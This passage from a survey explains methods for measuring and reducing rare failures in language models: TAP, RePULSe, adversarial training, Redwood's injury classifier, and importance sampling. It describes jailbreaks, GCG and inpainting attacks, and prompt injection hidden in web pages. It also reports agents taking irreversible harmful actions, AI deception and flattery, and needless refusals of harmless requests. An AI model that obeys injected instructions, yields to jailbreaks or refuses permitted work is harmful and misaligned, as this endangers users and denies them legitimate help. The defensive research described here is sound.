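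The right α also depends on the use. A very small one may suit medical advice but make a model needlessly cautious in casual conversation. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models of up to 8 billion parameters to take α as an input. Users can then choose how cautious a model should be without retraining it, but they still have to trade caution against helpfulness.

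### When average reward makes an agent more dangerous

*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary training can make failures more common. Its benchmark, SafeTask, contains 1,295 ordinary business tasks for agents, which are models that act through software tools. In about 12% of episodes, a hidden hazard makes acting directly likely to cause irreversible damage. The agent can check for the hazard first, but each check slightly reduces its reward.

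The table shows the percentage of hazardous episodes that ended in harm. "Told to check" means the untrained agent was instructed to make sure an action was safe before changing or deleting data.

| Model | Untrained | Told to check | GRPO | GRPO, penalties × 8 | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 85.5 | 99.7 | 94.3 | 66.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8 | 80.0 | 99.3 | 94.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9 | 70.5 | 99.0 | 95.9 | 56.9 |

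GRPO made all three agents more dangerous because skipping the check increased the reward on average. Making the penalties eight times larger helped only a little because GRPO scores each episode relative to others for the same request. It subtracts the group's average reward from each episode's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight with one harmful episode and seven equally good ones, the harmful episode scores about −2.6, however large the penalty.

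Adding a limit on the average harm rate did not help much either, since at least 96.8% of hazardous episodes still ended in harm. Another weakness of limits on averages is that a model can meet them by being very safe on some prompts while remaining unsafe on others. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls this "safety compensation".

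TAP (Tail-Aware Post-training) standardises rewards as GRPO does, then gives each episode a weight that grows exponentially as its reward falls. In the group of eight, this changes the harmful episode's score from −2.6 to −6.9. In a group split evenly between better and worse episodes, the scores stay close to 1 and −1, so TAP mainly strengthens the signal from unusually bad episodes. Rewards within a group become more alike as training proceeds, so without standardising, the exponential weights become nearly equal and the method gradually turns back into ordinary training. Without this step, Gemma-3-4B caused harm in 99.6% of hazardous episodes.

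TAP reduced harm below the untrained level for all three models, and on SafeTask the agents completed almost as many tasks as they did after GRPO. On a second benchmark, CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 31.2% of hazardous episodes before training and 86.3% after GRPO. After TAP it caused harm in none, because it had learned to ask for permission almost every time. But the gains were uneven, and for OLMo-3-7B on SafeTask, telling the untrained agent to check worked slightly better than TAP.

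These failures were also far from rare. Dong and colleagues made the hazards even more common by including one in 40% of training episodes, then reweighted the results to match the real frequency. They could do this because they knew what the hazard was and could switch it on. TAP can only give weight to a harmful episode that is already in the group. At a failure rate of one in a million, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight would contain a harmful episode.

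### RePULSe: training a second model to fail

Zhao and colleagues address the shortage of failures by training a second language model to produce them. Their method, RePULSe, combines ordinary reinforcement learning with training that lowers the main model's probability of writing those failures.

It starts from a target distribution that favours low rewards:

σ(s) ∝ p(s) · e^(−βr(s)).

The factor p(s) keeps the target on outputs that the main model might write, and β sets how much extra weight bad ones get. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million and a reward 10 points below that of every other output. With β = 2, the exponential multiplies the failure's odds by e^20, or about 500 million, so the failure makes up 99.8% of the target. As training changes p, the target shifts to whichever bad outputs are still most likely.

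Nobody can sample from this target directly, so the researchers train a proposal model q, which can start as a copy of the main model. For each prompt, they sample several answers from q, calculate p(s)·e^(−βr(s))/q(s) for each one, and divide each result by the total to get self-normalised importance weights, which sum to 1. They normalise the weights because they know the target only up to a constant factor. Averages that use these weights are slightly biased, unlike the importance sampling estimates of failure rates.

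The proposal should find as many kinds of failure as possible, since training does little about the ones it misses. Zhao and colleagues therefore train q to minimise

KL(σ‖q) = Σ σ(s) · log[ σ(s)/q(s) ].

KL(σ‖q) is a "mass-covering" measure, which becomes very large if q almost never produces outputs that are common under the target σ. Swapping σ and q gives a "mode-seeking" measure, which can be small even when q has found only one kind of failure. But the program has to estimate KL(σ‖q) from q's own answers, so it gets no direct signal about a failure that q has never produced. A simpler version of this training also tended to get stuck, because if all of q's answers to a prompt were identical, it made that answer even more likely. The version the researchers adopted has a second term that cancels the update in this case.

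Finally, the program trains the main model to minimise

(ordinary reinforcement learning loss) + λ · E[ log p(s) ], for s drawn from σ.

The first term keeps the average reward high. For the second, the program lowers log p(s) for each of q's answers, in proportion to its importance weight. In the two-output model, as long as the target consists almost entirely of the failure, this gives

dP/dt ≈ −2ΔP² − 2λP.

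The second term dominates once P is below λ/Δ. With λ = 0.1 and Δ = 10, this threshold is 1%, and below it P falls exponentially.

TAP and RePULSe are closely related. The gradient of RePULSe's added term is proportional to the gradient of entropic risk, the objective from which Dong and colleagues derive TAP's exponential weights. TAP estimates this gradient from the model's own samples, while RePULSe estimates it using a model trained to fail.

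Zhao and colleagues first tried applying REINFORCE to the bad answers, with the average reward of those answers as the baseline. This taught the main model to write the bad answers with above-average reward more often. Lowering the probability of all the bad answers avoids this problem. However, the importance weights add up to 1 even when none of q's answers is harmful, so the program then lowers the probability of the worst answers in a harmless set. Average performance suffers if λ is too high, and the best values were usually between 0.1 and 0.2.

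### What RePULSe has achieved

The first experiment was small enough to calculate the failure rate exactly. DistilGPT2, a small 2019 model, continued the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a failure was any continuation containing a token from a short list, mostly swear words. PPO and REINFORCE reduced the failure rate quickly at first and then made little further progress, as the two-output calculation predicts. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward. But reward was a poor measure of quality here, because the trained model wrote things like "member member". A second version added a penalty for moving away from the original model. The text became sensible again, and RePULSe still gave a better combination of reward and safety than REINFORCE with steeper penalties.

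They then trained two chat models on 20,000 prompts, a mixture of ordinary requests and ones meant to provoke harmful answers.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Parameters | 135 million | 1 billion |
| Maximum answer length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Counted as a failure | below −5 | below −7 |
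| Training runs per configuration | 10 | 5 |
| Test answers per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |

RePULSe needs samples from two models, which roughly doubles the computation per training step. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made two passes through the prompts and the others made four. The other methods were PPO, REINFORCE with and without steeper penalties, and a version of RePULSe that drew its bad answers from the main model instead of a trained proposal model.

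RePULSe offered a better trade-off between average performance and failure rate with both models, although with the smaller model the advantage appeared only at the lowest failure rates. It also beat the version without a trained proposal, which suggests that the search for failures produced at least part of the gain. RePULSe's lead was larger when all methods updated the main model the same number of times.

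Some trade-off was unavoidable because both experiments penalized moving away from the original model. With a penalty coefficient κ, the model with the highest average reward minus penalty gives each output s a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r(s)/κ), where r(s) is the output's reward. For the larger model κ was 2, so however long training lasted, it could reduce the odds of an output 10 points worse than a good answer by a factor of only e^5, or about 150. Reducing the odds further would lower the average reward minus penalty.

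The failure rates in these experiments were much higher than one in a million. In a related analysis, Zhao and colleagues averaged the results for the worst 0.01% of answers from the smaller model and the worst 0.3% from the larger one. They chose those fractions because the answers in them had about the same rewards as the failures, so the failure rates were probably around one in 10,000 for the smaller model and three in 1,000 for the larger one. At one in 10,000, a test of 50,000 answers finds about five failures. The tests were far too small to show whether RePULSe can bring a failure rate down to one in a million.

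The same reward model also supplied the training signal and scored the results. The researchers read samples and set strict thresholds so that most flagged answers would be seriously bad. But if the reward model gave a harmful answer a high score, the proposal would rarely sample it and the test would not count it as a failure.

Zhao and colleagues also tested resistance to attack by running an automated search for text that, when added to a prompt, would make the model comply with a harmful request. They used ten held-out prompts and counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 answers was a failure. Attacks appeared to succeed less often against models trained with RePULSe. This is promising, but ten prompts are too few to measure the difference precisely.

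### Would it work on a large, well-trained model?

RePULSe's advantage depended on training long enough for the main model to stop improving much. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model, training took longer to converge, and RePULSe did far worse than alternatives that had made twice as many updates. The researchers expect that RePULSe would eventually overtake them, but they lacked the computing power to check.

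Finding failures may be a more serious obstacle. If the main model fails once in a million answers, a proposal that starts as a copy of it will at first fail just as rarely. The proposal can still learn from answers that are merely worse than average, provided that gradually worse answers lead towards the failure. They may lead to rudeness in this way, but may not lead to a sudden act of sabotage. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a better-trained starting model may give the proposal little to learn from.

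Yang and colleagues similarly criticize related methods for needing examples of a rare event before they can learn to produce it. Their own proposals need no examples, so using one in RePULSe would be a natural next step, but researchers would still have to find a substitute signal that works for harmful plans.

As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a test of RePULSe on a larger model. Other recent work has different aims. For example, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains models so that their highest risk scores can be forecast more accurately. This would help a developer decide whether to release a model but would not necessarily make the model safer.

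A larger test would also create a new danger, because the proposal learns to produce harmful outputs. A proposal for a capable model could do serious damage if someone stole or leaked it. Its outputs become less harmful as the main model improves, since its target follows the main model, but a developer would still need to keep it secure throughout training and probably delete it afterwards.

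## Does adversarial training drive rare failures down?

RePULSe searches for bad answers to a fixed set of prompts. Adversarial training usually uses an attacker, either a person or a program, to search for prompts that elicit bad answers. Ordinary samples contain few failures, but the attacker can find more by trying prompts that almost never occur in ordinary use. However, the training examples then come from the attacker's distribution instead of D, so training may make the attacker succeed less often without much reducing the failure rate over D.

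### The loop and its objective

Adversarial training repeats four steps:

1. Search for inputs on which the current model fails.
2. Label what the search finds, using people or a detector, to confirm which outputs are failures.
3. Train the model on the confirmed failures, usually mixed with ordinary examples so that it stays useful.
4. Search again, because the model has changed and the old attacks may no longer work.

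The usual formula for this is a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ) ], for x drawn from D.

θ stands for the network's weights. L is the loss, a number that is high when the model behaves badly, and Δ is the set of changes that the attacker may make to the input. The inner maximum is the search, and the outer minimum is the training.

If Δ includes making no change, the inner maximum can't be lower than the loss on x itself. A model that withstood a perfect attacker on every input in D would therefore behave well in ordinary use. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why real training falls short of this. The attacker finds only some of the worst changes, and the developer has a finite set of training inputs instead of D.

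### What counts as success

After adversarial training, a developer may see fewer failures on the kind of attack used in training, fewer failures on new kinds of attack, or a lower failure rate in ordinary use. Evidence for one is often presented as if it were evidence for the others.

Suppose a model fails on 10 in a million ordinary inputs, and on 40% of harmful requests that end in a certain kind of nonsense string. If training removes all the failures caused by such strings and no others, the attack's success rate falls from 40% to zero. But if ordinary users send such requests once in a billion queries, the ordinary failure rate falls only from 10,000 per billion to 9,999.6. It can fall further only if the model learns something from the attacks that also applies to ordinary inputs. Yang and colleagues make the related point that finding an input that causes a failure through red-teaming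 does not show how often the failure happens.

### Redwood Research's story filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes an early attempt to reach very low failure rates in this way. The researchers gave a language model three sentences of a story and had it write a fourth. A failure was a sentence that introduced an injury to any character. The researchers trained a separate classifier, with 304 million parameters, to score each sentence for injury. The system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold and sampled another from the story model.

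The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled examples. Contractors then attacked it by writing injurious passages that it scored below 5%. GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attacks to produce more. In the last round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements. The three rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples. The researchers removed an equal number of the original examples each time, so that any gain would come from the kind of data and not the amount.

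The finished system used a very conservative threshold of about 0.2%, the lowest at which people found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injurious passages missed, ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
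| Harmless passages rejected, ordinary test | 25.5% | 24.5% |

After adversarial training, attackers needed about twice as long to find a failure, but results on the ordinary test did not change. Of the 100,033 passages in that test, 2.4% were injurious. Among the passages that the first classifier let through, the share was about 3 in 100,000, nearly 900 times lower. So almost all of the measured reliability came from an ordinary classifier with a strict threshold, before any adversarial training.

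The test was also too small to detect an improvement. Even if the first classifier had made both misses and the final one none, two equally reliable classifiers would produce that split by chance one time in four. Detecting that a failure rate has halved from one in 100,000 takes roughly five million samples from each system, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the change.

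Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* reports that adversarial training had not reduced the random failure rate and that the group's original announcement had been too positive. A team member using the tool took about 40 minutes to construct a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious. The contractors had to push the score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious, so they mostly submitted borderline cases, and the classifier had seen few examples of this kind.

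Redwood Research also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise the style of the attacks and reject passages in that style more readily, without becoming much safer on other inputs. More frequent retraining might have helped, because once the classifier rejected everything that looked like an attack, the contractors would have had to write attacks that looked like ordinary passages. The group did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails, since a small model and other poor choices could also explain the result.

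### Automated attackers

Human attackers are slow and expensive, so Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one model to attack another. The attacking model generated half a million questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, and a classifier checked the replies. About 3.7% of the questions, or 18,444, drew offensive replies. One attacker trained with reinforcement learning drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". The researchers did not train the chatbot on these failures. If they had used this attacker to do so, the chatbot would have seen mostly questions about being invisible.

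More recent methods train the attacker and the defending model together. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) updated the two alternately using GRPO. The attacker earned reward when the defender gave harmful answers. The defender earned reward for avoiding them and for answering harmless requests helpfully, so that it could not succeed by refusing everything.

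The researchers trained the defender, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, against attackers with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. The first four rows below show the percentage of prompts that produced harmful answers on four public test sets. The last two show the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

| | Before | 7B attacker | 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
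| WildGuardTest | 23.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 85.9 | 31.7 | 21.2 |
| DAN | 39.3 | 25.7 | 24.0 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | 99.2 | 95.6 | 88.8 |
| XSTest, harmless | 95.6 | 95.6 | 93.6 |

The training attacks came from requests in a different collection, AdvBench, so this is good evidence of transfer to new prompts. But the transfer was uneven: harmful answers fell by 93% on WildGuardTest and only 39% on DAN, a set of jailbreaks that tell the model it can "do anything now". Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may be because their attacker, like the one that kept returning to invisibility, had settled on a few ways of framing its requests. They tried two published methods for keeping the attacker's choice of tokens varied, but its main strategy stayed the same.

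The attacker also needed a head start, because when both models began without adversarial training, the defender quickly learned to deflect weak attacks and then had little left to learn from. Over three runs, removing the head start raised the average rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 32.1% and made the results vary much more between runs. Ordinary training slows down for much the same reason when failures become rare.

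All of these rates are very high by the standards of the first section. The lowest, 1.7%, is 17,000 failures per million attempts, although these are deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

### Attack prompts and ordinary language

Hu and colleagues try to explain why a model can resist an attack that took hours of computation, yet answer the same harmful request when someone translates it or puts it in the past tense. They argue that adversarial training has focused on finding the worst change to each training prompt and neglected the variety of prompts people might naturally write.

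Distributional adversarial training (DAT) works backwards from harmful answers. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage instead of only continuing it. Given a harmful answer, the diffusion model fills in a prompt that could have come before it, a technique called inpainting. For each harmful request in a training set, DAT generates 1,000 prompts and keeps the 16 that work best against the target model, for 1,600 in total. It then trains the target model to refuse these prompts while an attack makes small changes to the numbers that represent the input tokens.

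The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B. "Standard" is adversarial training on a fixed set of prompts, with the same changes to the token numbers. "Prompts only" uses the generated prompts without those changes.

| Attack | Untrained | Standard | Prompts only | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, repeated sampling | 33 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
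| GCG (computed string of tokens) | 39 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| PAIR (rewriting by another model) | 30 | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| Best-of-N (random alterations) | 99 | 0 | 88 | 0 |
| Inpainting | 98 | 88 | 23 | 32 |
| At least one of these | 100 | 88 | 88 | 36 |

Standard adversarial training worked well against three attacks not used in training but failed almost completely against inpainting. Training only on the generated prompts had the opposite weakness, and 88% of requests still got through when randomly altered. DAT combines the two methods and has no weakness as large as either one's. On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests after DAT, compared with 93% after standard adversarial training.

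However, DAT improves most over the standard method on inpainting, the kind of attack used in its training, although the test requests came from another benchmark. On the other attacks, the two methods differ by only a few points in either direction. The main comparison contains no translated or past-tense prompts, which were the original motivation. It is therefore too early to conclude that DAT closes the gap between training prompts and what people type.

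Two further experiments do support the idea that variety and realism matter. Increasing the number of generated prompts per request from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of inpainting attacks from 54% to 22%. Hu and colleagues compared models that answered the same number of harmless requests. The one trained on the most effective prompts resisted 78% of inpainting attacks, compared with 39% for one trained on the least effective.

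They also prove that if the loss is never larger than M, the risk measured on generated prompts is within 2Mε of the real risk, where ε is the total variation distance between the generated and real prompts (the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts). This bound doesn't help with rare failures, because even with M = 1, guaranteeing an error below one in a million would require ε below one in two million, and nobody can show that a text generator is that accurate.

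The row with no attack comes closest to a failure rate in ordinary use, because it measures how often requests succeed when someone simply asks several times. That rate fell sharply, from 33% to between 0% and 4%. But all 100 requests were harmful, and zero successes in 100 is consistent with a true rate of 3%. Drawing thousands of answers per request, as Angell and colleagues did, would probably uncover more failures here too.

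### When protection carries over

Two studies from November 2026 leave some kinds of attack out of training, and they reach nearly opposite results. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, the parts of a network that combine information from different tokens. When the training data included plain harmful requests, hand-written jailbreaks and computed token strings, the model rejected 96.6% of attacks. With only plain harmful requests, it still rejected 96.4%, so searching for attacks to train on contributed little to the result.

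In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), adversarial fine-tuning hardly worked. The paper compared each trained model with a control trained on the same number of extra examples, none of which contained an attack. Training on text with scrambled characters lowered the success rate of that same attack by only 5.8 percentage points, and lowered the success rate of Unicode attacks that were not in the training data by 3.7. Training on any single kind of attack changed the success rate of attacks on descriptions by at most 0.6 points.

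One possible explanation is that a jailbreak still contains a harmful request, which a model can learn to notice regardless of the surrounding text, whereas scrambled characters and misleading descriptions have little in common. A before-and-after comparison needs a control like the one in *Antares-Smaug*. Without one, readers may credit adversarial training with an improvement that any extra training would have produced.

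### What the laboratories report

OpenAI uses the adversarial training loop on a product, an agent that browses the web for its user (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping the agent will follow them. OpenAI trained an automated attacker with reinforcement learning to find injections that work. According to ITPro, the company continuously trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker and prioritizes attacks that currently succeed. OpenAI does not expect this to eliminate the problem, and writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

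Anthropic's reports compare each new model with its predecessors. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 also refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably, but it turned down more legitimate ones. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless answers to harmful requests and one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. These comparisons show that safety and helpfulness can improve together, but not how much adversarial training contributed, because successive models differ in many other ways.

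### The cost in needless refusals

Training a model to refuse attacks tends to make it refuse harmless requests that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. XSTest measures how often a model answers such harmless requests. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, DAT reduced Llama-3-8B's score from 66.0% to 46.4%, about the same as standard adversarial training, and Qwen2.5-14B's from 74.8% to 46.4%. Giving more weight to ordinary behaviour during training recovers most of the loss, but DAT is then only about as robust as earlier methods.

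The Microsoft defender lost at most two points on XSTest, but its compliance with harmless WildJailbreak requests fell by more than ten points when it was trained against the stronger attacker. An earlier method, AdvGame, produced fewer harmful answers on WildJailbreak (8.5%) and DAN (10.3%) but scored only 81.2% on XSTest.

For rare failures, this drop in compliance can easily outweigh the benefit of training. Suppose a service receives a million queries a day, and 1% are harmless but look suspicious. If compliance with those queries falls by 20 percentage points, the service refuses 2,000 more of them a day. If the original failure rate was one in a million, training can prevent at most one failure a day. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how harmful that failure is.

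The Redwood filter avoided most of this problem because a story has many acceptable next sentences, so the system could reject a good one and try again. But someone who asks a factual question usually needs a particular answer. Anthropic deliberately accepts some unnecessary blocking for its most capable models. In September 2026, it reported that the safety classifiers around Fable 5.1 would continue to block some harmless uses because the model's cybersecurity abilities required a wider safety margin.

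### Failures common enough to measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) automated the choice of training method. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery, compliance with jailbreaks and obedience to injected instructions, in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes and receive a score on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

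For each of the ten failures, the top method improved on the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for. The gains also appeared on models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on every failure they had proposed ideas for, although the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

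Variety mattered here too, since the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised a single benchmark. The jailbreak benchmarks covered computed suffixes, role-play and rewording. The score was a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve on even one benchmark.

The same approach worked on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on around 2,400 examples, that model scored 65% on an audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

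The agents could make progress because ordinary sampling can measure all ten of these failures. Each attempt produced a score within minutes, and better methods scored higher. A benchmark of a few hundred questions cannot provide a useful score for a one-in-a-million failure. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the agents need a benchmark to optimise against. They suggest rare-event estimates like those of Angell and colleagues as a possible replacement for the score. They also suggest a model that predicts which new failures are likely to appear in the next generation.

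### Estimating what a search has missed

A developer who has run the loop for a while will have a collection of failures and will want to know how many kinds are still missing. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking codes in the Second World War, gives a partial answer. It estimates the chance that the next find will be of a new kind as

(number of finds whose kind has appeared exactly once) / (total number of finds).

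If a search has found 400 failures and 60 of them are of kinds seen only once, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 60/400, or 15%. The reasoning is that a failure picked at random from the 400 can stand in for the next find. It is new compared with the other 399 only if its kind appears once, which is true of 60 of the 400. At that rate, the developer should expect it to take about seven more finds to reach a new kind.

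*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for this estimate. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error after N independent finds is no more than

1/N + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ)/N).

For N = 400 and 95% confidence, that is 26 percentage points, so the guarantee allows anything from 0% to 41%. Reducing it to 5 points takes a little over 10,000 finds. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the usual error is much smaller.

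Software testers already use the method with programs that feed software many generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) counts every test input, including the harmless ones, to estimate the chance that the next input reveals something new. If the 400 failures came from 100,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt finds a new kind of failure is about 60/100,000, or 0.06%. The estimate covers only errors that the testing program can reach.

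That restriction is serious for language models. The attacker that kept asking about invisibility would produce hundreds of similar failures and very few kinds that appeared only once, so its Good–Turing estimate would be close to zero. That estimate would be correct for that attacker but almost useless for predicting what any other would find. The method also assumes that failures are drawn independently from a search that doesn't change, but attackers trained by reinforcement learning change as they go, and Redwood's contractors reused tactics that had worked. Once the developer trains the model on the failures, the old estimate no longer applies.

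The result also depends on what counts as a kind. Nearly all failures will belong to a kind already seen if the developer sorts them by broad topic, whereas nearly all will be new if every new wording counts as a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the same statistics to gaps in the data behind deployed systems, treats the choice of categories as a key step. For adversarial training, a sensible rule would be to put two failures in the same kind if training on one fixes the other.

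A developer can check whether a search is too narrow by running a different one. If the first attacker's estimate is 2%, but 30% of the failures from a second attacker are of kinds the first never found, the first stopped finding new kinds of failure long before it had found them all. Neither percentage is a failure rate in ordinary use. To calculate that rate, the developer would also need the importance weight of each failing input.

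## How is importance sampling related to adversarial training?

Importance sampling and adversarial training both need inputs on which the model fails. In work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Wu and Hilton argue that training a model to lower its failure rate, as estimated by importance sampling, amounts to finding failing inputs and training on them. ARC's summary of the work, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, calls this "essentially just adversarial training". A short calculation supports their claim about which inputs to train on, but adversarial training in practice gives those inputs very different weights.

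### The gradient of the failure rate

As before, let p(x) be the probability of input x under D, and r(x) the chance that the model fails on it. The failure rate is

P = Σ p(x) r(x).

Training changes r(x) but not p(x), so ∇P = Σ p(x) ∇r(x). Since ∇ log r(x) equals ∇r(x)/r(x), we can write ∇r(x) as r(x) ∇ log r(x). Dividing by P then gives

∇ log P = Σ [ p(x) r(x)/P ] · ∇ log r(x).

The terms in square brackets add up to 1, and by Bayes' rule they are the probabilities of each input given that the model has failed. The gradient of the log failure rate is therefore the average of ∇ log r(x) over failing inputs, with each input drawn in proportion to its probability times the model's failure rate on it. Suppose one input has a probability of one in a thousand and makes the model fail 1% of the time, while another has a probability of one in a million and always makes it fail. The first causes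 ten failures per million queries and the second causes one, so the first should get ten times as much training.

To follow this gradient, a developer has to find inputs on which the model fails and make failure less likely on each, as adversarial training does. A commenter on *Online Learning 2*, a post about Jessica Taylor's idea for learning to avoid catastrophes, makes the same connection. The commenter points out that the ideal distribution of risky inputs is the distribution of inputs given that a catastrophe occurs, and calls the method adversarial training.

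The formula also explains why training on failures can avoid the slowdown that affects training on a model's own samples. If every training example is a failure, the developer follows the gradient of log P, which does not necessarily shrink as failures become rarer.

Angell and colleagues note that the same distribution is the perfect proposal for measurement, so a sampler that measures a failure rate well should also be good at finding examples to train on. RePULSe applies this idea to outputs. Zhao and colleagues briefly tried a version that targeted only failures, as the formula requires, but it did worse than the version that favours low rewards in general. They suspect this is because targeting only failures gives no signal when none of the sampled answers is a failure.

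### When the gradient is zero

At temperature 0, r(x) is either 0 or 1. A tiny change to the model's parameters almost never changes which token has the highest logit, so ∇r(x) is zero almost everywhere. Wu and Hilton use this setting in their experiments. They suggest gradient descent only for estimates that vary smoothly with the model's parameters, and they did not train a model this way.

A developer can get around this with a smooth substitute for r(x). If a failure means choosing one particular token, a natural starting point is the logit margin, which Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use as a score:

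m(x) = (logit of the harmful token) − (highest logit of any other token).

The model fails when the margin m(x) is above zero. One smooth version of the failure chance is 1/(1 + e^(−m(x)/τ)), where a smaller τ makes the change from 0 to 1 more abrupt. With τ = 1, an input with a margin of −5 gets a failure chance of 0.7%. If most inputs have that margin and the true failure rate is one in a million, the smoothed rate is nearly 7,000 times too high, and training mostly affects inputs that never fail. With τ = 0.25, the same inputs get a failure chance of about two in a billion. But the gradient then depends almost entirely on inputs close to failure, which are hard to find.

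Answers sampled at temperature 1 do not need this substitute, because their probabilities already change smoothly with the network's weights. The detector can still be a yes-or-no rule.

### From naive sampling to worst-case search

Nobody can draw directly from the distribution of failing inputs, so Wu and Hilton use a family of proposals that approach it with the help of a score s(x), which is higher for inputs that seem closer to failure:

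q(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(s(x)/T).

T is a temperature for the search, separate from the temperature at which the model samples tokens. For any T, this q maximises the average score minus T times KL(q‖p), a measure of how far q is from D. A very high T heavily penalises any difference from D, so q stays close to D and the method is almost the same as naive sampling. As T approaches zero, q concentrates on the highest-scoring input with nonzero probability under D, and the method becomes worst-case search.

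Suppose the model always fails on two groups of inputs and never on others. Group A makes up one in 10,000 inputs under D, and group B one in ten million. The score is 5.3 for A, 16.1 for B and 0 for harmless inputs. The table shows the share of each in the proposal.

| T | A | B | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (naive sampling) | 0.01% | 0.00001% | 99.99% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 0.002% | 99.9% |
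| 1 | 1% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.00004% | nearly 100% | 0.00001% |

At T = 0.5, almost every draw is a failure, but 1,000 draws would almost certainly miss A and give an estimated failure rate of one in ten million, about a thousand times too low. At T = 1, the same number of draws would include about ten inputs from A and give a reasonable estimate. No temperature raises A's share of the draws much above 1%, because B scores so much higher.

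*Online Learning 2* states a similar requirement for training. The learner's guess at the risky inputs must contain "a grain of truth", meaning it gives every risky input at least some known fraction of its ideal probability. The time needed for training then depends on that fraction instead of on how rare catastrophes are. In the example, the fraction is about 0.01 at T = 1, 0.0001 for naive sampling and 0.0000004 at T = 0.5, so a search that is too narrow can be worse than naive sampling. The post acknowledges that it may be very hard to find a guess that meets this requirement for every model considered during training.

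Wu and Hilton chose T by trying nine values between 0.2 and 5 on more common events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. The best values ranged from 0.3 to 5, depending on the model, the kind of input and the sampler. Choosing T this way means assuming that a temperature suited to common failures also suits rare ones. Wu and Hilton think that tuning on more and rarer events would probably have improved their results moderately.

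Many attacks also restrict the search, for example to small changes to an input. In a footnote about attacks on a network's activations, ARC describes this kind of search as sampling at temperature 0 from points whose original probability is above some minimum.

### Two ways to draw from the family

Wu and Hilton built two samplers on this formula. Both start from fixed-length inputs whose tokens are independent under D, and count an input as a failure if one chosen target token gets the highest logit.

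Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probability of each token separately. It gives every possible token at every position a score, which approximates how much the target logit would rise if that token were there. The approximation comes from the gradient of the target logit, averaged over many inputs. The procedure is:

1. Set all the scores to zero, so that the proposal is the same as D.
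2. Draw a batch of 256 inputs from the proposal.
3. Add up the importance weights of the failing inputs and divide by 256 to get the batch's estimate of the failure rate.
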